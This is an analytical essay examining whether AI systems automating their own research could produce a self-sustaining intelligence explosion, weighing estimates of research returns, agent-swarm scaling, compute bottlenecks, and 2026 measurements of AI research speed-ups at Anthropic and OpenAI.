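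A 1% improvement in algorithms has two effects on the next improvement. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, so they contribute more to research. The economists calculate the strength of the second effect by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, then add it to the first. If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the numbers of human researchers and chips don't grow.

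For example, suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the output of new improvements by 0.3%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to research output. The second path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%, for a total of 0.7%, which is too little to sustain the loop. If AI later does more of the work, so that each 1% of capability adds 1% to research output, the total is 1.1% and the loop sustains itself. These numbers are invented, but they show how the loop can become self-sustaining as AI takes on more research, even if ideas get no easier to find.

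Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if one extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents came out is 9%.

If research productivity grows 15% per ECI point, it doubles every five points. At 9%, doubling takes eight points. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to about a doubling of METR's time horizon. Research productivity would therefore have to double each time the time horizon does, but at the estimated 9% per point it rises by a little over half.

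The 9% figure is based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and faster engineers don't necessarily produce proportionally faster research. Cunningham and colleagues call the uncertainty "vast". They see ample evidence that the gain per point has been growing lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Such an acceleration might not last, since the elasticities could fall again when some input runs short.

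A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. In a simple growth model of this kind, with people and chips increasing at a steady rate, a loop with 60% of the strength it needs (the ratio of 9 to 15) eventually makes progress 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would be with no loop. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it suggests that a near-doubling like the one METR reported at Anthropic can happen well short of a runaway.

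### Naam's factor of five to ten

Naam published his estimate on 27 September 2026, twelve days after the date on the economists' paper. He concluded that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". On the economists' figures, the gain per ECI point would have to be only about 1.7 times larger.

In his October follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam attributes the loop's weakness to diminishing returns at every step. Several modest losses can combine into a large one. If a loop has three steps and each passes on half of a proportional gain, only an eighth comes back, so the loop would have to be eight times stronger to return the full gain. If each step passes on 70%, about a third comes back, and the loop would have to be only about three times stronger. These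 percentages are illustrative and not Naam's inputs, but any estimate that multiplies steps together will be this sensitive to small errors in each step.

His factor also implies that AI is currently adding little to the pace of progress. Under the same growth model, a loop with a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength makes progress only 11% to 25% faster in the long run. METR later found a much larger speed-up at Anthropic. Both can be right if that speed-up is a temporary effect of new tools, but if it persists, Naam's factor looks too high. He said that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that people should update the estimate as the data change.

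### Today's loop and a fully automated one

These two estimates can both be right, because they partly address different questions. Forethought asks what would happen once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of a feedback loop in which people still do much of it.

Suppose r is 1.4, Epoch's central estimate for image recognition. The loop then sustains itself if a 1% gain in software raises research output by more than 1/r, or 0.71%. Under full automation, research output rises by the whole 1%, because the same chips can run 1% more researchers, and the loop accelerates. If today's loop has 60% of the necessary strength, research output currently rises by only 0.43%, which is too little. These numbers are only a sketch, because they mix ECI points with software efficiency, but they mean that a weak loop in 2026 is little evidence about whether a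 fully automated one would run away.

Naam describes his figure as a result about today's loop, but he adds that diminishing returns would remain even if fully autonomous AIs did all the research and coding. This is true, and Forethought's model includes diminishing returns too. That leaves open whether they would still be strong enough to stop the loop. If a fully automated loop also fell short by a factor of 5 to 10, r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, equivalent to a k of 5 to 10. This k would be much steeper than the square and cube laws he suggested in 2014, and r would be far below the lowest value on Forethought's list, which is 0.8 for chess. His figure is therefore more plausible for today's loop than for a fully automated one.

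### What counts as research effort?

The estimates also differ in what they measure.

| Estimate | Research input | Progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Mostly the number of researchers | Less computing power for the same performance, adjusted upward for new abilities | r of about 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips |
| Garicano and Imas, as Smith summarises them | Research spending | Gains in AI capability | Ideas probably getting harder to find |
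| Cunningham and colleagues | Human researchers and AI systems | ECI points | 9% more research productivity per point, where 15% is necessary |

Estimates of the pace of software progress largely agree. Epoch estimates that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months, and Forethought uses this estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every 9 months. Because these estimates of output are so close, the disagreement about returns probably comes from different estimates of the research input.

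The choice of input alone can decide the answer. In an invented example where people and computing power contribute equally to research, software doubles twice a year, the number of researchers doubles once, and the computing power for experiments doubles three times.

- An economist who counts only researchers sees two doublings of software for one doubling of effort, and gets an r of 2.
- Another economist counts both inputs with equal weight. Total effort doubles twice a year, so r is 1.
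- A company then automates its research but gets no more chips. Only the number of researchers grows now, so doubling it adds just half a doubling of effort and half a doubling of software. The r that matters to this company is 0.5.

Estimates based on the same history variously imply a runaway, a steady exponential and a slowdown. Those based on headcounts are the most optimistic because they credit researchers with progress that came partly from more computing power. This is a serious problem for the estimate of 1.4, since AI companies have increased their computing power enormously, and it is why Forethought adjusted the estimate downward. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics made a similar complaint about METR's findings. They pointed out that spending on computing power seems to be driving Anthropic's gains in capability, and that the spending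 is growing even faster than the gains.

The right size for the correction depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the loop dies out if labour and computing power can't easily replace each other, but that better-designed experiments might let extra labour achieve more with the same chips.

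Headcounts can also bias r downward. Ekerdt's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* argues that the American research sector took in less able researchers as it expanded. Using data from 1960 to 2021, it estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 37% to 53%. If so, research effort grew less than the number of researchers, and headcounts overstate the decline in research productivity.

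Suppose software doubled five times while the number of researchers doubled four times, giving an r of 1.25. If the researchers' average ability halved over that period, effective effort doubled only three times, and r is 1.67. Ekerdt's data cover all fields, and AI may be different because its high pay has attracted very able people. But his result is especially relevant to automation, because a company can double the number of copies of its best AI researcher without lowering their average ability.

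The remaining choice is what to count as progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving AI, from the broad ones the wider economy needs. A general index such as the ECI could miss an accelerating loop in narrow capabilities. It could also give too optimistic a picture if AI got better at optimising research benchmarks without finding the other kinds of improvement that AI needs. The chess and image-recognition figures measure efficiency, so they can't capture the value of new abilities. The first AI able to do a new kind of research might matter more than a hundredfold cut in the cost of running an old one.

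These differences explain much of the disagreement. Counting spending instead of people lowers r, and studying today's loop instead of an automated one makes a runaway seem further away. Someone who corrected for both would still have to decide how much past progress came from computing power. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing. Those figures would narrow the range of estimates more than another estimate based on headcounts.

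### How short can a round get?

The timing table leaves out the fact that AI development happens in rounds, so even an r well above 1 might not produce the table's vertical asymptotes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a loop made of rounds has an asymptote if and only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite and the total gain grows without limit. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies intelligence by an astronomical and growing factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years, and there is an asymptote even if each round adds a small and shrinking amount, as long as the sum of these amounts grows without limit.

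This is easy to miss in a calculation based on doubling times. A doubling time can shrink toward zero while the rounds stay the same length, because a single round can contain many doublings. In Ord's example, a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples its input has the same doubling time as one that takes one second and doubles it.

Some kinds of improvement allow much shorter rounds than others. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades and designing better pre-training takes months, while an AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But the very short rounds cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own tools without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

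Forethought thinks training could get much faster. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a training run to a third of its length and still have ten times as much effective computing power as before. Repeating this enough times would bring training time close to zero. Ord doubts that anyone can get that far, and he seems right, since engineers have to run at least some computation to find out whether a new model is better. But training runs now take several months, so they could still get much shorter.

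A minimum round length would change the shape of an explosion but wouldn't necessarily make it slow. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of six months, the continuous formula reaches infinity after 20.5 months. A version with a minimum round length keeps the rest of the calculation the same, but improvements take effect only at the end of each round, and every round lasts three months.

| Month | Continuous improvement | Three-month rounds |
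|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 68 | 12 |
| 21 | No value (infinite at month 20.5) | 28 |
| 24 | No value | 88 |
| 27 | No value | 500 |
| 30 | No value | 9,100 |

The asymptote is gone, but the thousandfold mark is delayed by only seven to ten months. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth in both columns. Training time would therefore prevent a fast takeoff only if the rounds were long or the gains per round were limited; ruling out infinite growth is not enough.

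Estimates of r also cover only the levels of ability that AI has already reached, a limitation that better data can't remove. Ord gives the example of a system whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth is faster than exponential but still finite on every date, although many models would treat the initial rise as a sign of approaching infinity. He regards an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how far companies can shorten their rounds of pre-training and later training, and he suggests requiring companies to report how long these rounds take.

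## Whether more copies and more computing power can make up for the difficulty

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that twice as many AI researchers will do twice as much research. If that is right, a company that automates its research can respond to rising difficulty by running more copies of its AI researchers. It could run thousands or millions of them, and Patel estimates that each would do perhaps 50 times as much work per week as a person. But more researchers might only make the same discoveries sooner, without making harder ones possible.

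The Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound, is a good example of the difference. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of the problem, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. For the second half, known as the mass gap, he knows of no such starting point and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". It's unclear whether even a thousand researchers of Balaban's ability would find a way to start.

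### Naam's ladder of diminishing returns

In his October essay, Naam argues that extra agents mostly buy speed. A large group can solve many problems faster, but its advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. He describes several ways in which output can depend on the number of agents:

- **Proportional:** Twice as many agents produce twice as much.
- **Power law:** Output grows as the number of agents raised to a power below 1. At an exponent of 0.5, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times.
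- **Logarithmic:** Each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount.
- **Sub-logarithmic:** Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may hit a ceiling.

Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows output growing with the logarithm of team size, or more slowly. Models of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from adding researchers. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, output is proportional to the number of researchers. On Naam's reading, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

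The table applies these rules to 100 agents and to a billion, with a single agent's output set at 1. The numbers were calculated from the formulas and are not Naam's measurements.

| Rule | 100 agents | A billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times per doubling | 570 | 2.5 trillion |
| Proportional | 100 | 1 billion |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 25 | 2 million |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 10 | 32,000 |
| Logarithmic (one extra unit per tenfold increase) | 3 | 10 |

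A logarithmic rule would be enough to prevent a runaway. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 20% more research than the last and doubles the number of agents the same chips can run. If output were proportional to the number of agents, each doubling would take 60% as long as the one before. Under the logarithmic rule in the table, the doublings get slightly shorter at first, but the sixth takes about as long as the first, the eleventh 1.5 times as long, and the twenty-first 5.5 times as long. The loop slows down even though the returns to research in this example are nearly 4 by the usual measure.

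However, Naam's evidence measures how much better larger teams do on hard problems, while the models depend on how much faster larger teams improve software. A test score can level off because the test has a maximum, or because the remaining problems are far harder, even if the team's research output is still growing. A billion agents is also a huge extrapolation, since the largest runs so far used about ten thousand. Naam says that the experiments aren't perfect and that new evidence could change his conclusion.

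He also distinguishes copies of today's models from the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined. Amodei assumes that each of these minds is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields. Evidence that adding more of today's agents helps little doesn't show what a million minds that capable could do together.

### How extra agents help

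The simplest way to use many agents is to have each try the whole problem independently. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 10 agents, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000. If each has a one in a billion chance, 10,000 agents have about a one in 100,000 chance. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent and these figures are too high.

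Agents can do much better if they can check each step. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing all 20 on a single attempt is about one in a million. If ten agents try each step and pass on a correct answer, the team has a 98% chance of solving the whole problem. An agent working alone could also solve it by retrying each step until it succeeded, which would take only 40 tries on average. The team is faster, but it is more capable only if the lone agent can't keep going, for example because the work exceeds the amount of text it can handle at once.

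The newsletter Understanding AI describes Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 5.5, in which going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement and adding more helped much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. This is good evidence for Naam's view that more copies get work done faster.

A September 2026 paper from researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley is evidence for the opposite view. Teams of agents scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, which is consistent with the 20-step example. Nobody knows yet whether these results extend beyond a few cases.

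Larger groups can even do worse. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested agents on a game in which each sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to Bug's Croatian article *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can There Be Too Many AI Agents?"). Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps that each confirmed their own view. Li, Li and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network with over two million AI agents. Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* reports that the agents together did not outperform a single leading model on complex reasoning tasks.

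Neither setting is much like a research lab. The flag game rewards consensus, whereas a researcher can settle an argument by running an experiment. Moltbook is a social network for agents, and two million people on a social network wouldn't automatically form a good research institute either.

Training might also change the results. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to exchange messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted this shift in August 2025, arguing that agents need to avoid interfering with each other's work and can benefit from sharing promising approaches. If a team stops improving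 beyond ten agents because its model never learned to work with others, a team using the next model may keep improving with many more.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The most famous swarm worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down into a singularity in the mathematical sense, with speeds growing without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can.

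International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations. OpenAI then ran roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write), or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century.

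OpenAI didn't test how much the number of agents mattered. Brown said on Patel's podcast that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Perhaps 1,000 would have done nearly as well, but large runs are too expensive to repeat for comparison. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He works on multi-agent AI himself, so he had no obvious reason to play down its role.

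It is also unclear how much the agents benefited from other people's work. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour of a breakthrough. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that the company denied seeing their work before its release, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

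OpenAI's proof is probably correct, but mathematicians haven't fully verified it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved on the day OpenAI announced the proof, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it at that point. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

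On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid starts out calm and no outside force acts on it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. The article described the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved before that week.

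Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that day, which bears on Naam's doubt that parallel agents will produce conceptual breakthroughs. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people value the problem partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Independent mathematicians used several programs to confirm that the steps in the code were valid. But the proof runs to 17 million lines, and according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. If it does, that would be evidence that today's models can help make conceptual breakthroughs, but not that running more copies makes breakthroughs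 more likely.

### When speed becomes ability

In AI research, the difference between speed and ability may not matter much, because a swarm that runs experiments faster helps produce a cleverer model sooner, even if the swarm itself doesn't become cleverer. Understanding AI therefore describes swarms as a possible new way of turning computing power into performance, as giving models more time to reason was in 2024. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

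Economists describe the loss from crowding with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. If λ is 1, a thousand researchers work a thousand times as fast as one. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a thousand agents would work 32 to 126 times as fast as one. If the same range applied to Navier–Stokes, 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days instead of the swarm's 88 hours, and one agent would have needed one to six years, assuming it could have kept going that long. On this estimate, a smaller team could have achieved the same result, but more slowly.

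Ord notes that his range matches economists' estimates for human teams. Estimates of r that use numbers of human researchers already include the loss from crowding, because people in a growing field also duplicate work and get in each other's way. If AI teams lose about as much as human teams, there is no reason to lower those estimates for swarms. But if Naam is right that the returns to extra agents are only logarithmic, the estimates are much too high for a loop that grows by adding copies.

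Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once may depend on technology. Suppose a field has 200 promising questions, each of which takes at least a month to investigate. Beyond a certain number, extra agents can't speed up the work until the answers suggest new questions. Forecasters would then need to know how quickly progress increases both the research effort available and our ability to use it in parallel. The essay still forecasts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence is especially incomplete about when this will happen.

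### The experiment bottleneck

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. More agents can't replace these tests entirely, and the agents run on chips that could be running experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, and its research output is the square root of the product of the number of chips used for agents and the number used for experiments. An even split produces 500 units of output, while using 900 chips for agents and 100 for experiments produces only 300.

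Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that the company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. OpenAI may not have had enough chips to run more experiments, or most of the tokens may have gone to other work. The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality, since agents that spend more time planning might run fewer experiments and learn more from each.

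Whether extra agents can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company will raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by 2%. If it is 0, the company needs the two in a fixed ratio, like drivers and taxis.

A standard formula shows what this means for a company that adds researchers (L) but keeps its computing power (C) fixed:

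output = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Starting with L = C = 1, output changes as follows. The rows for 0 and 1 use the values that the formula approaches.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, output has a ceiling however many agents the company adds. But the ceiling rises steeply with the elasticity, from 2 times the starting output at 0.5 to 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. Even if AI research needs both labour and computing power, that doesn't rule out a large burst of progress.

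Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means researchers can replace computing power fairly easily. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly zero.

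The results differ because the two models measure computing power differently. Suppose a company's research computing grows a hundredfold, while the amount needed to train a leading model also grows a hundredfold. In the baseline model, computing power rises a hundredfold, but in the second model the number of experiments stays the same because each one has to be a hundred times as large. Over the decade, computing power became cheaper but experiments near the frontier became more expensive, so the same spending decisions lead to opposite conclusions about how easily companies replace one input with the other.

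The baseline model is closer to the truth if small experiments usually predict the results of large ones, and the second model is closer if they often don't. Most researchers probably face a mixture of the two situations. Also, a company with a fixed stock of chips could improve its algorithms while keeping its AI models the same size, so the number of frontier experiments it could run wouldn't have to fall.

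The data also come from four companies during a period when people did nearly all the research. Agents that work day and night might design experiments differently, such as by stopping unpromising ones within minutes. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, AI labour is already adding something that chips alone don't. But this doesn't show how far a company could go without buying more chips.

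### What each side has to show

People who expect copies to overcome the difficulty could make their case in two ways. They could show that a large team solves problems that a small team of the same model can't, however long the small team works. The Microsoft–Berkeley task that only a team finished is early evidence of this. Or they could accept that copies only make research faster and show that faster research still compounds. For that, output has to keep rising substantially as companies add agents, and the agents have to learn enough from a limited number of experiments.

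Sceptics have to show that the limit on useful team size remains when companies train agents to work together. The Opus 5.5 results cover one model, at an early stage of that training. Naam's case becomes much stronger if its successors also gain little from more than ten agents when they have enough time. If the useful team size grows to 100 and then to 1,000, today's limit will seem to have come from too little practice at working together.

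AI companies could test this by giving teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies the same research problem and letting each team work until its results stop improving. They could then repeat the test with different amounts of computing power for experiments. Comparing the final results would show whether larger teams can do better work or only work faster, and varying the computing power would show how well extra copies make up for having fewer chips. The best possible result would have to be unknown, because on a test with a maximum score every team might level off at the same point.

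## What the measurements of 2026 say about whether and when a takeoff begins

Estimates of returns and of useful team sizes are mostly about what would happen once AI does nearly all the research. In 2026 several organisations, some with data from inside the AI companies, tried to find out whether AI has already started to speed up its own progress. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the organisations measured different things: how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves, and whether that pace is still rising.

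### Automation, speed and acceleration

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how large a part Claude plays in the company's AI research. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Naam points out that Anthropic's graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

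More automation makes research faster, but research doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. Suppose AI takes over 26% of a project's working time and does that part instantly. The project then takes 74% as long, so progress is 1.35 times as fast. If AI's share stays at 26%, the pace rises no further, and it may fall as the easy discoveries run out. Progress would be twice as fast at a share of 50% and ten times as fast at 90%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work.

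Progress can also speed up while people stay in charge of everything. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. A researcher whose AI assistant cuts two days of coding to an hour still makes all the decisions, but she can test many more ideas.

A runaway requires the pace of research to keep rising. If new tools double the speed of research once, its speed in successive years might be 1, 2, 2 and 2. In a runaway, it might be 1, 2, 4 and 8. The two sequences are the same for the first two years, so evidence that research has doubled in speed is consistent with both.

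### Time horizons and benchmark scores

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI improves. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, and it depends heavily on that choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

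METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its test in January 2026, the trend since 2024 looked much faster. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's own January table gave 89 days for models since 2024, and several later readings gave about four months.

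This is an acceleration, but AI doing AI research probably didn't start it, because the faster trend began in 2024, when models could contribute little to research. The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by spring 2026, so the test can't show whether progress sped up again later in the year.

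Epoch AI's index, the ECI, has no such break in 2026. In September Epoch estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Either rate implies that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months, since Epoch equates five points with one doubling. This agrees with the later readings of METR's data. Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that everyone in the debate accepts that capabilities are improving at a steady, rapid rate.

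A steady trend is evidence against the claim that progress across the industry is already running away, but AI could still be contributing to that progress. If ideas get harder to find, keeping up the old pace takes more and more research, and AI may be supplying some of it.

### OpenAI's fifteen minutes

OpenAI's data on its own research tasks are a better test of whether AI could do the work alone. The company grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and recorded how often its models finished them with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which the models succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. The results for July alone were similar.

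The 80% horizons on benchmarks are 12 to 44 times as long as the one in OpenAI's research. METR estimated 3 hours for Mythos Preview, and Naam used Epoch's rule to extrapolate about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The AI 2027 scenario had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, while acknowledging that the tasks aren't the same.

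Several differences between the tests probably contribute to the gap:

- Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and automatic grading. A researcher's request may leave out half of what she wants, and she also judges whether the result is useful.
- The people who set the standard times for a benchmark usually start without knowing the code. Someone who has worked on a system for a year may need 15 minutes for a job that would take a newcomer hours.
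- A researcher who sees an agent going wrong will often step in. The task then counts as needing help, even if the agent would have recovered.

An 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger. Suppose 14% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing access to a file or unclear instructions. The success rate then can't exceed 86%, and it falls to 80% once length causes 7% of the remaining requests to fail. On a benchmark without the unrelated failures, the model would still succeed 93% of the time at that length. Fixing those failures could lengthen the research horizon a lot without making the model smarter.

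OpenAI's success rate on tasks lasting two to four hours was 46%, up from 23% in March. If the 46% counts only unaided work, a smooth curve through it and Naam's estimate puts the 50% horizon at somewhat over two hours, about nine times the 80% horizon. The ratio for Opus 4.5 on METR's test was almost eleven. The models in OpenAI's research therefore seem to succeed and fail in a similar pattern to models on the benchmark, but on shorter tasks. The rise since March also suggests that an 80% horizon can stay flat while agents get much better at long tasks.

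Naam argues that autonomous self-improvement would require an AI to complete many research tasks in a row, including some that take people weeks or months. An agent that succeeded at 86% of quarter-hour steps and couldn't correct its mistakes would finish a three-hour task only 16% of the time. The reported rate is 46%, so agents are presumably catching some of their own errors, but that rate is still far too low for them to work unsupervised for a month.

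In the Princeton-led case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, the agents did all the engineering but made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue, a failure that more reliable coding wouldn't fix. The original authors rejected both papers. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But the result fits the data from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI does a great deal of the work and people still decide what is worth doing.

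### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own progress comes from METR's report of 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had not expected this. Because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power, a large acceleration would normally require much faster growth in some input to research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

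The near-doubling in benchmark scores comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists them by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says they finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document on abilities and risks that Anthropic publishes with a model) had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

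*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

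Adding models from other companies to the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case some of the speed-up is a return to normal.

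The mix of tasks could explain why Anthropic's index rises faster than Epoch's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed in spring 2026 that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the highest scores in Epoch's. He recommends watching Anthropic's index because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. But a company may tune its models to the tests it uses every day. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility after the release of Mythos Preview, whose scores had jumped sharply.

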